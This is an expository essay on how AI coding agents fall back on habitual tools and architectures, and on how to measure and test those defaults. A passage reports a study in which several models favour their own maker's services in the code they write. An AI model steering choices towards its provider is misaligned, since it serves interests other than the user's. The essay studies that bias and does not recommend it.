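# Default Solutions in AI Coding Agents: How to Find Them, Test Them and Count Their Costs

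## What a default solution is and when it is a mistake

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Users rarely specify every technical decision, so the agent makes the rest, such as which database to use, how many layers the code has and what happens when a step fails. It often makes the same choices across very different projects. A default solution is the library, architecture, optimization or code pattern that an agent produces when the request doesn't determine the choice. Many default solutions are sensible. Others waste money, slow the software or make it harder to maintain, and these can be hard to identify because the software usually still runs.

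In *Why AI-Generated Personal Software Should Default to Plaintext*, Lyu (2026) describes asking an AI assistant to build a personal CRM (a customer relationship manager, here just a log of conversations with people at work and reminders to follow up). The assistant produced a Python backend and a SQLite database, with linked tables for contacts and interactions and migration scripts, which change the structure of a database that already holds data. Lyu would have kept the notes in a text file. Lyu grants that the code followed established engineering practice, but that practice developed around services with millions of users, and one person's notes come to a few megabytes over many years.

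The assistant's choice of SQLite was not clearly a mistake. SQLite is one of the lightest databases, since it keeps everything in one file and needs no server. Lyu also concedes that language models are poor at filtering a large text file, which a query language can do in one line, and that complex queries, large amounts of data or simultaneous writers call for a real database. We can't tell from the finished code whether anything about this job led the assistant to use a database, or whether it would have built much the same thing for a bank.

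In mid-2025, *Claude Code Is All You Need* compared two versions of a specification for a web application that splits shared expenses. They were identical except that one ended with five lines of technical direction, which included using a single PHP file, SQLite and no frameworks. With those lines, Claude Code produced a working file of 900 lines. Without them, it produced a separate client and server, with about 1,000 lines across 15 files and 500 MB of dependencies, and users could not register. Each version was run only once, and the successful prompt had been refined over earlier attempts, so the broken registration may be bad luck. The client-server split is harder to attribute to the task, since both versions asked for the same features.

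### How an agent arrives at a choice

A coding agent combines a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, tools and context. The martinfowler.com tutorial *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI* shows that a harness can take little work to build. It starts with a chat program and adds a function that runs the project's tests and returns the output to the model. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research agent whose first versions followed the ReAct pattern, in which the model alternates between reasoning about the next step and using a tool to carry it out. In a loop like this, a passing test is often the best evidence the model has that it can stop.

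Harnesses differ in what they show the model. (Other authors call the harness a scaffold, as in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares thirteen agents.) *Harness Engineering* (2026) studied the source code of eleven agents and found that they read a codebase with ordinary file and text search. Several also load instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, in which a team tells agents how its project works. The same model can therefore make different choices in two harnesses, or in two repositories under one harness.

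The model's own tendencies come from two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text and code, and patterns common there become likely outputs. In post-training, it is trained further on human preferences, demonstrations or tasks that a program can check. In *How AI coding agents choose your stack*, Ong looked for tool preferences in the published system prompts of Claude Code and Codex (the standing instructions their makers supply) and found the prompts largely neutral. Ong attributes the agents' choices to a mixture of training data, the working environment, vendors' influence and signals from the user.

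Documentation can also supply a default. *Assistants, Not Architects* (2026) tested how ChatGPT and Gemini configured the deployment of a hotel-booking application made of 18 small services. They largely reproduced the configuration recommended in the application's documentation. The study tested chatbots, but the same mechanism applies to coding agents.

### Habit and cost

Showing that an agent has a default requires watching it choose more than once. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) strip a small repository of every example that might guide the agent, run the same task in many fresh sessions, and count an option as the default if the agent picks it in more than half of them. They tested six minor choices, such as whether a program returns an identifier as a number or as text. For each one, all four agents had the same default.

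That rule identifies a preference. It leaves open whether the preference responds to the problem. Let *X* stand for the features of a task on which a choice ought to depend, such as the number of users or the platform the code will run on, and let *C* stand for the option the agent chooses. The choice is habitual to the extent that *C* does not vary with *X*. In the extreme case,

P(*C* = *c* | *X* = *x*) = P(*C* = *c*), for every option *c* and every task *x*,

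so that knowing the task gives no help in predicting the pick. The cost of a choice is a separate quantity. For option *c* on task *x*,

loss(*c*, *x*) = cost(*c*, *x*) − min over *c*′ of cost(*c*′, *x*),

which is the cost of the chosen option minus the cost of the best one available. It is zero when the agent has picked the best option, and otherwise positive.

A hypothetical agent sets up PostgreSQL, a full database server, in nine out of ten runs for a private diary, and just as often for a shop with a thousand simultaneous customers. Its choice doesn't depend on the number of users. The shop may lose nothing by this, but for the diary the loss is the extra work of maintaining a server instead of a file. An agent that always picks the same option loses nothing if that option is best everywhere, and an agent whose choices vary a great deal can still do badly if they depend on how the request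 is phrased rather than on what the user needs.

A count of picks is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of whether a default is a mistake. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) recorded PostgreSQL in 73 of 125 database picks, but they say they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in training data.

A default solution is a misfit when its loss is above zero, meaning that it is worse for the given problem than an available alternative by a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because one option can run faster than another but take more work to maintain. A default is unexamined if somebody adopted it without checking whether it suits the problem, even if it does.

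Whether an unexamined default is a mistake can depend entirely on where the code runs. *Claude Code wrote good code but still picked the wrong architecture*, from the software consultancy Chariot Solutions, describes a small service, built with Claude Code, that processes recordings of Zoom meetings. Claude Code designed the service to acknowledge each notification from Zoom immediately and then do the main work in the background. That pattern works on an ordinary server, so a developer who deployed it there without checking would have been lucky. But this service ran on Google Cloud Run, which by default cuts processing power to almost nothing between requests and shuts down idle machines. Several jobs finished, and then a larger one stopped partway without any error.

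Choosing a familiar tool is different when someone has first checked it against the project's needs. *Are you over-engineering your Claude Code projects?* (Hultberg, 2026) describes a personal list of restaurants that Hultberg had put on Supabase, a hosted database service with built-in user accounts, because it was Hultberg's standard choice. The site had one user. For a new project, Hultberg went through the needs: several users, access rules for individual rows, and actions that the database triggers by itself. Supabase met those needs, so the default passed the check. The restaurant site did not need Supabase, but using it there did almost no harm until both of the free databases that Supabase allows were in use. *X* therefore includes what else the owner wants to build, and it can change after the choice is made.

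A default solution can be a poor fit without being too elaborate. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a full list of features but no architecture. In three trials it built working systems with a flat structure, in which every part wrote to one shared store. The judge's overall score was 5.08, compared with 8.42 when the prompt included a short description of the intended architecture. Much of that gap reflects rules that were missing from the first prompt, so it is weak evidence that the flat version would have served its users badly. The result does count against the idea that agents always overbuild.

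### The case for defaults

Familiar tools come with documentation and years of other people's bug reports, teams can hire people who know them, and reviewers who have seen a pattern many times can check it quickly. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) criticizes models for favouring popular libraries where the task does not need them, but it also credits well-known tools with faster prototyping and easier interoperability. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) says that the narrow set of web technologies on which several app builders converge makes knowledge easier to pass on, but also concentrates exposure to any one vulnerability.

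Agents add a new reason to choose the default. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes that teams choosing a technology should consider how well a model writes code in it. If the agent makes fewer errors in the popular framework, that framework saves work for a team that relies on the agent, and the formula above should include that saving. The argument is sound but somewhat circular, since a model's skill with a tool probably depends on the same abundance of examples that made the tool its default.

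Human programmers have habits too. Hultberg's unnecessary database was a human default, and the agent helped remove it in one evening. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents import libraries in line with the norms of each language's community, and that the new dependencies they add are mostly for testing and tooling. The paper interprets this choice of dependencies as caution. Larsen and Moghaddam, cited in the literature review of *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), found no change in the number of architectural "smells", or warning signs of poor structure, after Java projects adopted agents.

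Agents can also drop their defaults. When Zhu and colleagues filled the repository with code that used the opposite of an agent's default, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. The task told them to keep to the existing code's conventions, so the trials partly tested whether agents follow instructions, but the preference gave way easily. Agents sometimes ask a question before choosing. Ong and Vikati could not identify a clear pick in 357 responses, and in 136 of those Claude Code had asked a question instead, for instance about the expected volume of work.

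Checking a default also takes effort. Let *k* be the effort a check takes, *p* the probability that the default is a misfit, and *L* the loss that catching the misfit would prevent. The check is worthwhile only when *p* × *L* is greater than *k*. It probably never is for the format of an identifier in a weekend project, but even a small *p* is enough when a choice is hard to reverse or can lose a customer's data. Agents have lowered *k*, as Hultberg's evening suggests, so some checks that were once not worth doing now are.

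### Why a misfit can stay hidden

Leaving this to judgment is a problem because *p* and *L* are hard to see from inside a project. Tests are the usual safeguard, but they check behaviour, which can be correct under either option. Zhu and colleagues wrote their tests so that either option in each pair would pass. Much the same is true of ordinary software, where a text file and a database can both return the right contact. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a set of repair tasks for agents, includes two reference repairs for each task. One passes the functional test but breaks a stated engineering requirement, and the other satisfies both.

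Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,787 design constraints from past code reviews in six projects, such as rules about where a program should handle errors, and matched them to 495 issues for agents to fix. Fewer than half of the fixes that passed the tests also met all the design constraints for their issue. Passing the tests had almost no association with meeting the constraints (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was at most 0.11). A language model judged compliance and may have made errors, and a broken project rule is not always the result of a default. Even with these limits, the finding means we can't assume that code which passes its tests is probably well designed.

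One of Yu and colleagues' examples comes from Django, a widely used web framework. A database query was returning duplicates, and a contributor fixed it by adding a call to distinct(). The patch passed every test and the project accepted it. Developers later found that it failed with PostgreSQL and removed it. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different fix. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it made the same obvious fix as the contributor and passed every test.

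Tests also often run in a different environment from the deployed software. Chariot Solutions' integration tests ran the service on a local machine, where nothing throttles the processor between requests, so they could not have exposed the fault.

Calculating the loss in the formula requires the cost of both options, but nobody builds the alternative. Konrad and colleagues point out that an agent can select a framework, a database, a login system and a hosting arrangement together within seconds, without recording its reasons. Daily Python Projects' *SQLite, Postgres, or Supabase* describes a user who accepts whatever database came with a habit tracker because the tracker works. Agents do sometimes name other options. In the responses analysed by Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's survey, SQLite was the most frequent second choice among databases, with 35 explicit suggestions. But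 naming an option doesn't establish its running time or hosting bill.

Judging an agent's choice therefore starts with recording what it picks when the brief leaves the matter open. The next step is to change one requirement and see whether the pick changes. The third is to measure the pick's drawbacks, whether it is a stock speed-up such as a cache or a layer of structure that nobody requested. A habit with known drawbacks is worth tracing, both back to its source in training, the harness or the repository and forward to the shared codebases, packages and research that inherit it. Rules about which choices need a human's attention come last because they depend on knowing which habits do damage.

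## Recording what an agent picks when the choice is left open

An open brief is a task description that deliberately leaves a technical choice unstated. Running an agent on the same open brief many times shows whether it has a default. The share of runs in which the agent chooses a given option is that option's pick rate. Most of the work is in making sure that nothing in the brief or elsewhere on the machine suggested an option to the agent.

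In February 2026, Ong and Vikati put 100 short requests to Claude Code, five wordings in each of 20 categories such as databases, payments and email. They used four small starter projects: a project-management site in Next.js (a framework for JavaScript web applications), a data-processing service in Python, an invoicing app that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. Not every category suited every project, which left 270 combinations of request and project. Each of three models answered all 270 three times, giving 2,430 responses. Schipper (2026), in *Nobody asked for it*, tried fewer tasks on many more agents, using 23 models in five harnesses. Each of the 266 runs started from an empty directory.

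### Writing the brief

Schipper's briefs were a few sentences long. One asked for a web service that stores bookmarks, another for a command-line tool that converts CSV files to JSON, and the last for a library that calls an unreliable outside service. The bookmark brief listed what a bookmark contains and what users can do with it, and required the data to survive a restart. It specified TypeScript but no framework, database or test tool. Schipper specified the language because models have their own language preferences, which Twist and colleagues studied. The first Gemini run without that instruction produced Python code.

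The wording of a request can decide which solution an agent picks, even if it names no tool. *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) repeated the February requests with a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Five of the requests concerned feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off without a new release. When the request asked for a feature-flag service, the agent named the product PostHog in all nine answers. With the other four wordings, it wrote its own system in 32 of 36 answers. Anyone who had tested only the request for a service would have concluded that the agent always picks an existing product.

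The starter project is part of the brief too. Claude Code chose FastAPI for every web interface in the February study's Python project, but that project already used FastAPI, so the result is not evidence of a preference.

### Starting clean

Coding agents load information from a user's home folder, such as settings, notes from earlier sessions and connections to outside services. Schipper therefore gave every run a new process, an empty directory and a home folder that held only a login. Without these precautions, Claude Code loaded Schipper's Gmail and calendar connectors, and Google's Antigravity loaded Schipper's tool servers.

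For the February study, Ong and Vikati reset the project between requests with two Git commands. These restore the project's files but skip anything Git is set to ignore, which often includes installed packages, so one run can leave hints for the next. Amplifying later had to repeat the Python runs for the Fable comparison because of contamination in June. By July the firm was also wiping sessions, giving each run its own profile and disguising the names of working directories, which might otherwise reveal that the task is a benchmark.

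Testing in a clean environment shows how the agent behaves as its maker ships it. A team that wants to know what the agent does on the team's own machines should keep its usual settings and instruction files, and between runs clear only what the previous run left behind.

An agent may also run a different model from the one named in its menu. Schipper read the model's name from each agent's session records and flagged every run where it differed from the menu, a check that "turned out to matter".

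Some agents ask a question instead of choosing. Schipper always gave the same reply: "Choose whatever you think is best and build it." This produces a pick for every run, but the tally no longer shows that the agent had doubts, so it's worth recording the question too. Ong and Vikati sent no reply and left such answers out of the pick rates, which can change a result a great deal. In their feature-flag category, Claude Code wrote its own system in 55 of the 80 answers with a clear pick, or 69%. Its share of all 135 answers could be anywhere from 41% to 81%, depending on what it would have chosen in the 55 without a clear pick.

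### Turning runs into labels

A person or program then has to decide what the agent chose in each run. In the February study, a separate Claude Code process read every answer and extracted the main recommendation. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these extractions by hand and found about 85% correct. In one of their published examples, Claude Code was asked for a database and recommended PostgreSQL together with Drizzle, a library for working with databases, but the extraction process recorded Drizzle as the main recommendation.

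Text patterns did no better. Ong (2026) used them to label 1,470 answers in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* and estimated from spot checks that about 90% of the labels were correct. Ong then reviewed every answer manually and corrected 224 labels, or 15%. Written rules seem to help. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave two independent coders 60 answers and a set of written labelling rules, and the coders agreed on 59 of the labels.

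Even with accurate labels, each option's share depends on how finely the labels divide the options. In the February study, PostgreSQL received 73 database picks and Supabase received 30. Supabase runs on PostgreSQL, so grouping the picks by database engine rather than vendor raises PostgreSQL's share from 58% to 82%.

Schipper labelled each run from its source code alone, ignoring the README (the project's written introduction) and the tests. This method is better for learning what an agent builds, because many of Amplifying's requests are for advice ("what should i use"), and an agent may recommend one tool in conversation but install another when it does the work. Whenever a rule mislabelled a run, Schipper turned that run into a test case, fixed the rule and labelled everything again.

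It also helps to check that the software works. Schipper installed and started every project and tried its main functions. Thirteen models passed every time, while Solar Mini 4 passed in two of nine runs. Several apparent failures came from faults in Schipper's test, which then had to be rerun on every project. A broken program still shows which database the agent chose, but a habit found in programs that often fail is a different finding from one found in working programs.

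### A model's own habit or everyone's

A high pick rate may reflect a quirk of one model or a convention that all models follow. To tell these apart, Schipper counted how often two runs of the same model made the same choice and how often runs of two different models did.

Let *p*ₘ(*c*) be the probability that model *m* picks option *c*. Two runs of model *m* agree with probability

Σ *p*ₘ(*c*)², summed over all options *c*,

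and a run of model *m* agrees with a run of model *n* with probability

Σ *p*ₘ(*c*) × *p*ₙ(*c*).

If two hypothetical models each pick the first of two web frameworks 80% of the time, two runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whether they come from the same model or not. If the second model instead picks the second framework 80% of the time, two runs of the same model still agree 68% of the time, but runs from different models agree only 32% of the time. This gap indicates a habit peculiar to a model. A default can also exist without a gap, since two models that always pick the same framework agree 100% of the time on both measures.

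### How many runs are enough

Ten identical picks in ten runs look conclusive. They are good evidence of a preference, but they leave its strength quite uncertain. The standard textbook interval is useless here, because it shrinks to nothing when every run agrees. The Wilson interval, which Ong and Vikati use, does not have this problem. If *p̂* is the observed share in *n* runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

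[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

When all the runs agree, *p̂* = 1 and the lower end simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). For ten runs this is 10/13.84, or about 72%. An agent that picks something else more than a quarter of the time could still make ten identical picks in a row.

| Runs, all with the same pick | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
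| 3 | 44% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 35 | 90% |
| 73 | 95% |

Zhu and colleagues count a choice as a default if the agent picks it more than half the time, which takes fewer repeats to establish. With ten runs, nine matching picks are enough because the lower end of the confidence interval is 60%, but eight leave it at 49%. Repeats can be quick, depending on the model. In Schipper's test, the median run took 0.9 minutes for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 39 minutes for Solar Mini 4.

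This all assumes that the runs are independent draws from the situations of interest, but repeats of one wording in one project are not independent. The usual correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per combination of wording and project, and *ρ* is how strongly those answers resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Ong and Vikati's 162 picks in one category came from 20 combinations, with about eight answers each. If *ρ* were 0.5, those picks would carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval would widen from 89–97% to 81–98%. Running ten wordings once each therefore usually gives more information than running one wording ten times.

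An agent's picks can be consistent across repeated runs and still depend on how the request is worded. In the February study, all three runs with the same model, wording and project chose the same package manager (a program that installs other people's code) 93% of the time, and no category was more consistent. But the most common pick changed for two of the five wordings.

### What Claude Code picked

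Of the 2,430 responses in the February study, 2,073 contained an identifiable pick. When Claude Code named a product, it often named the same one for a given category. GitHub Actions, which tests and publishes code automatically, accounted for 152 of the 162 picks in its category, and the payment service Stripe accounted for 64 of the 70 in its category. Other categories had no clear favorite.

| Category | Most common pick | Picks | 95% interval | All three runs agree |
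|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions | 152 of 162 | 89–97% | 93% |
| Payments | Stripe | 64 of 70 | 83–96% | 87% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 64 of 71 | 81–95% | 80% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL | 73 of 125 | 50–67% | 80% |
| Feature flags | Home-made code | 55 of 80 | 58–78% | 53% |
| Caching | Redis | 32 of 77 | 31–53% | 47% |
| Real-time updates | Home-made code | 15 of 72 | 13–32% | 40% |

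Totals like these can hide differences between projects. All ten exceptions to GitHub Actions came from the Next.js site, where GitHub Actions had a share of 73% to 80%, depending on the model. In the other three projects, its share was 100%. PostgreSQL took 90% of database picks in the Next.js site and 77% in the Python service, while Claude Code usually picked Supabase for the browser app. For hosting, Ong and Vikati found that Claude Code chose Vercel in all 86 of its picks for the two JavaScript web projects and mostly Railway for the Python one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds were never its main choice. Claude Code's defaults therefore vary with the kind of project, but this study can't show whether they also respond to what the project's users need.

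Claude Code wrote the feature itself in 252 cases, or 12% of the picks. Ong and Vikati present this as the most common pick, which is true, but the comparison slightly favors home-made code because it can turn up in any category, while GitHub Actions can turn up in only one. Feature flags and login systems account for 107 of the 252 cases. In the Python project, Claude Code wrote the login system itself every time. When Ong and Vikati reread 50 of the home-made cases, about 80% were genuine, so the true total is probably nearer 200.

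Changing the wording of a request affected the agent's pick less than changing the project did. On average, the top pick in a category stayed the same for 76% of the wordings. When given the same request three times, the agent made the same pick every time in 73% of cases and three different picks in 2.5%.

Ong and Vikati found that Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 shared a top pick in 18 of 20 categories when compared within each programming language. That count is generous, since they shared a top pick in only 38 of 54 cases (70%) when compared project by project. In the Next.js project, for example, Sonnet 4.5 chose the database library Prisma in 79% of its picks, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle in all of them. All three models come from Anthropic and probably learned from much the same data, so even this agreement is weak evidence that the picks are good.

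Claude Code asked a question first in 136 responses and asked for permission to go ahead in another 68. Responses without a clear pick were most common for feature flags and background jobs (work that a program does outside a user's request), at about 40% in each. The right answer in both categories depends on scale, so the questions look sensible.

The February figures rely on self-labelled answers, and it is difficult to separate a tool's quality from its frequency in training data. Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells measurements and "prioritized playbooks" to companies that want agents to choose their products, so it gains if readers believe that agents' picks are consequential and that vendors can change them. I trust the counts more than the claims about markets built on them, especially since the firm published the raw responses from this study.

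### How the picks move with the model and the language

Newer Claude models write more of the code themselves. On the February requests, home-made code was 11.0% of Sonnet 4.5's picks, 20.5% of Opus 4.8's and 21.4% of Fable 5's. (The February report gives 9.5% for Sonnet 4.5 because it divides by all responses rather than by identifiable picks.) The change was largest in caching, or storing earlier results for reuse. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did in 16 of 28 answers.

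Ong and Vikati attribute the rise to growing capability. They may be right, but the newer models also have more recent training data, and the firm tested them several months later. The test setting also favours home-made code. In one answer, Fable 5 wrote that it had built its own login system because Supabase needed an account that only a human could create. A team that already has a Supabase account might get a different pick. Some of the home-made code was also meant to be temporary, since all 16 caches came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement.

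Some picks differ sharply between agents from different companies. In March 2026, Ong gave the same requests to Claude Code and to OpenAI's Codex in five projects, and they had the same top pick in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those seven, the shared pick was home-made code, a label that covers any design the agent wrote itself, so the two agents' systems may have little in common. The agents differed most on Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Claude Code picked it in 19 of 30 answers and Codex in 4 of 30, and the 95% intervals (46–78% and 5–30%) do not overlap. Codex picked the feature-flag product Statsig in 20 of 75 answers, and Claude Code never did. Anthropic owns Bun and OpenAI owns Statsig, but the counts are not enough to establish whether ownership is the reason.

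In July 2026, Ong and Vikati compared Claude Sonnet 5 with two Chinese models, Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. Each model ran in its maker's own harness and answered 60 requests twice in English and twice in Chinese, across up to five projects, for 1,860 responses in all. In English, the three chose from mostly the same tools. Each pair had the same top pick 59% to 63% of the time, and the Chinese models agreed with Claude about as often as with each other. GLM-5.2 repeated its own top pick in only 65% of reruns, slightly more often than it matched the other models, so few of its English choices seem specific to it.

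Vendors that mainly serve mainland China received less than 2% of the English picks. In Chinese they received 20% of Claude's, 26% of Kimi's and 31% of GLM's, although no request mentioned China. Some top picks would have changed on any rerun, so the effect of translation has to be set against that noise:

| Model | Top pick changed on an identical rerun | Top pick changed on translation | Difference |
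|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21% | 30% | 10 points |
| Kimi K3 | 30% | 47% | 18 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 35% | 61% | 26 points |

The subtraction is rough, but it suggests that about two thirds of Claude's changes were noise. The rest may not be bias. Google's push notifications don't reach Android phones in China, and shoppers there pay with Alipay, so an agent that treats the language as a clue about the users may be choosing better. The shift was largest for text messages and push notifications, and zero for search tools. Many Chinese answers also gave separate recommendations for users in China and abroad, instead of replacing one vendor with another.

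Not every agent has a settled set of tools. In October 2026, Amplifying found that Meta's Muse built its apps on four different stacks, while OpenAI's Dots defaulted to OpenAI's own hosting platform.

### Fields the brief never mentioned

A default can be much smaller than a choice of product. Schipper's bookmark brief said that a bookmark has a URL, a title and optional tags. In 69 of 83 runs (83%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 90% if we treat the runs as independent), the agent added an unrequested creation date field. A creation date takes little space to store and is useful for showing the newest bookmarks first, so adding one may be a good habit. Models from many makers do this, which suggests that it is a convention in software development.

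Schipper also found that each family of models has a recognisable set of preferred tools, so the runs contain both kinds of default. Some of the differences may come from the harnesses, which set different levels of reasoning. Freebuff, for instance, ran GLM 5.3 Flash at its maximum reasoning level and the Solar models with no reasoning.

Two of the newest GPT models were exceptions and used only the fields in the brief. Each GPT-6 model had nine runs across three tasks, so only about three were bookmark runs. By the same Wilson formula, a model that adds no extra field in three runs could still add one in up to 56% of runs.

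## Testing whether the choice fits the task

A high pick rate doesn't show that a choice is wrong, because the popular tool may be the right one for the task. For the same reason, agents' picks shouldn't be judged against an even spread. The study protocol *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) rejects that standard for library choices because the candidate libraries are rarely equally suitable.

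Ong and Vikati found that agents' choices vary between repositories, but this variation doesn't prove that the choices fit the task. One can test fit by comparing the choice with a known good solution, by changing one requirement and checking whether the choice changes with it, or by asking the model what it would recommend and comparing its answer with the code it writes.

### Comparing the choice with a reference solution

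Twist and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic, and the open models Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder and DeepSeek LLM. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers used them as chatbots, without tools or a harness. The method still works, although the results are out of date.

The exercises came from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks that each have a reference solution. Twist and colleagues discarded tasks whose description named a library from the solution, which left 525. Each model answered each task three times.

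NumPy, a library for numerical computing, was the clearest case of models adding a library missing from the reference solution. The reference solutions for 305 of the 525 tasks do not use NumPy, but for 192 of those 305 tasks, at least one of the 24 answers imported it. Individual models added it in 25% (DeepSeek LLM, 76 tasks) to 54% (Claude 3.5 Haiku, 165 tasks) of the 305 tasks. Models added other popular libraries much less often. They added pandas, a library for tables of data, in 15% to 21% of the tasks whose reference solution lacks it, and the machine-learning library scikit-learn in fewer than 2%.

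Some of the extra use came from the prompt, which required the models to "choose, import and use at least one external library." One task was to generate a list of random integers for each of several letters and compute the mean of each list. Python can do this without an external library, but a model that answered this way would have violated the prompt. Twist and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with softer prompts. Making the external library optional, or not mentioning it, did not displace the favourites or substantially reduce their use. Imports fell only when the models were instructed to keep to the standard library unless strictly necessary, and the libraries they still imported came from the same familiar set.

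A solution can differ from the reference and still fit the task, because the reference is only one of several good answers. An extra import may not even add a package. For example, pandas, Matplotlib and scikit-learn all depend on NumPy, so a program that uses one of them already has NumPy installed. The paper's most quoted figure, that up to 45% of the tasks in which a model imported NumPy had a reference solution without it, therefore counts differences rather than mistakes. Finding the mistakes would require running both versions and comparing them on a stated measure, such as installation size or running time.

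Each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries across the 525 tasks, about as many as the 34 used across all the reference solutions. Twist and colleagues interpret the low count as a lack of diversity, since more than 7,000 Python libraries passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025, but it reflects the exercises as much as the models.

The researchers also looked for promising libraries that the models underused, judging promise by growth in GitHub stars (bookmarks users give projects they like). Pandas appeared in 58% of the tasks. Polars, a newer library for the same work, appeared in none, although it had twice the growth in stars. When prompted for a web server, the models used Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%.

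Stars measure interest, but they don't show that Polars would have been better for the small tables in these exercises. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that downloads or the number of dependent projects would add useful information. The comparison also puts the older models at a disadvantage, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ends in September 2021, when Polars was about a year old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the newest models in the group, already used FastAPI more often than Flask, by 48% to 39%.

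When several options are equally good, there is no reference to compare with, but other models can serve as one. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, chose 20 tasks that need an outside service, such as speech recognition or message delivery, and confirmed from official documentation that several companies offer a comparable one. They then measured how often each of ten models chose services from its own maker or its maker's close partner, and subtracted the rate at which three models with no stake in those services chose the same ones:

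bias = (model's share for its own provider) − (average share among the three control models).

The subtraction removes the effect of a service's general popularity among models. When writing single pieces of code, six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias towards their own provider, with a maximum of 18.8 percentage points. The maximum rose to 39.2 points when models worked as agents to build ten-file repositories.

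This bias means that something other than the task influenced the choice. It doesn't necessarily make the software worse, because the alternatives could do the same job. The method can't detect a habit that all models share, because the subtraction cancels it out.

### Projects that call for speed

Writing a whole system in the wrong language does much more harm than habitually importing NumPy. Twist and colleagues asked the same eight models to "write the initial code" for five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice: a web server for many simultaneous requests, a cross-platform graphical application, a low-latency trading platform, a library for running tasks in parallel, and a command-line program for system-level work. The prompts named no language, and each model answered each one 100 times, for a total of 4,000 responses.

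Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58% of combinations, not of responses). JavaScript was the most common in eight. No response used Rust, a compiled language designed for speed and memory safety. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models used Python most often. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used Java in 63% of its responses and C++ in 30%.

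These results are better evidence of misfit than the NumPy counts, because the trading prompt stated a requirement that Python struggles to meet. They still depend on the researchers' judgment of each language, because nobody measured the programs' speed. That judgment is sound for a trading platform but weaker for a graphical application, which spends most of its time waiting for the user. "Initial code" can also sound like a request for a sketch, for which Python is reasonable.

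Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word, could have distorted the comparison. Twist and colleagues left it at each model's default, 1.0 for the closed models and 0.6 or 0.7 for the open ones, so the closed models may have used a greater variety of libraries partly because their temperature was higher. They repeated the language prompts on GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder at four temperatures from 0 to 1.5. GPT-4o mini's choices became slightly more varied as the temperature rose, but Qwen's did not. Even at a temperature of 0, which should make a model nearly deterministic, GPT-4o mini wrote 73% of its web servers in JavaScript and 27% in Python.

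The reruns also showed a larger shift in Qwen's choice of language for the parallel-processing library. In the main experiment, it wrote the library in C++ in all 100 responses. In the temperature experiment, with the same prompt, it wrote Python in 56% to 69% of responses at every temperature. An unannounced change to the hosted model between the two batches could explain this. Whatever the cause, a comparison is safer when both sides run in the same period, ideally in alternation.

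Agents from 2026 still rely heavily on Python. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents carry out research projects in 13 areas of computer science, from the initial idea to a finished paper. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex and K2.5 in Kimi Code. Across 117 papers, the agents wrote the experiments almost entirely in Python, with some shell scripts. They wrote no files in C, C++, Rust or Go, even for topics such as operating system design, where C or C++ would be more usual.

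The pattern resembles the older one but is weaker evidence of misfit, because these topics had no speed requirement like the one in the trading prompt, and a Python simulation can be enough to test an idea about scheduling. Python would be a misfit if the experiment's conclusion depended on the code's real speed.

Agents use a much wider range of libraries in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* examined 26,760 code contributions by agents and counted 3,988 different external libraries, about a hundred times as many as any of the eight models used on BigCodeBench. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the contributions span four programming languages and 1,832 repositories, and the surrounding code often determines which library to import. For Python alone, the study counted 948 libraries in 530 repositories.

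Additions to a project's list of required libraries are a cleaner test, because the agent is bringing in something new. Only 1.3% of contributions added any, but the 2,128 additions covered 1,119 different libraries. Much of that variety came from a few contributions that set up entire new projects. The finding is good evidence that agents don't use the same fixed shortlist everywhere, but it doesn't show whether each library suited its project.

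### Changing one requirement

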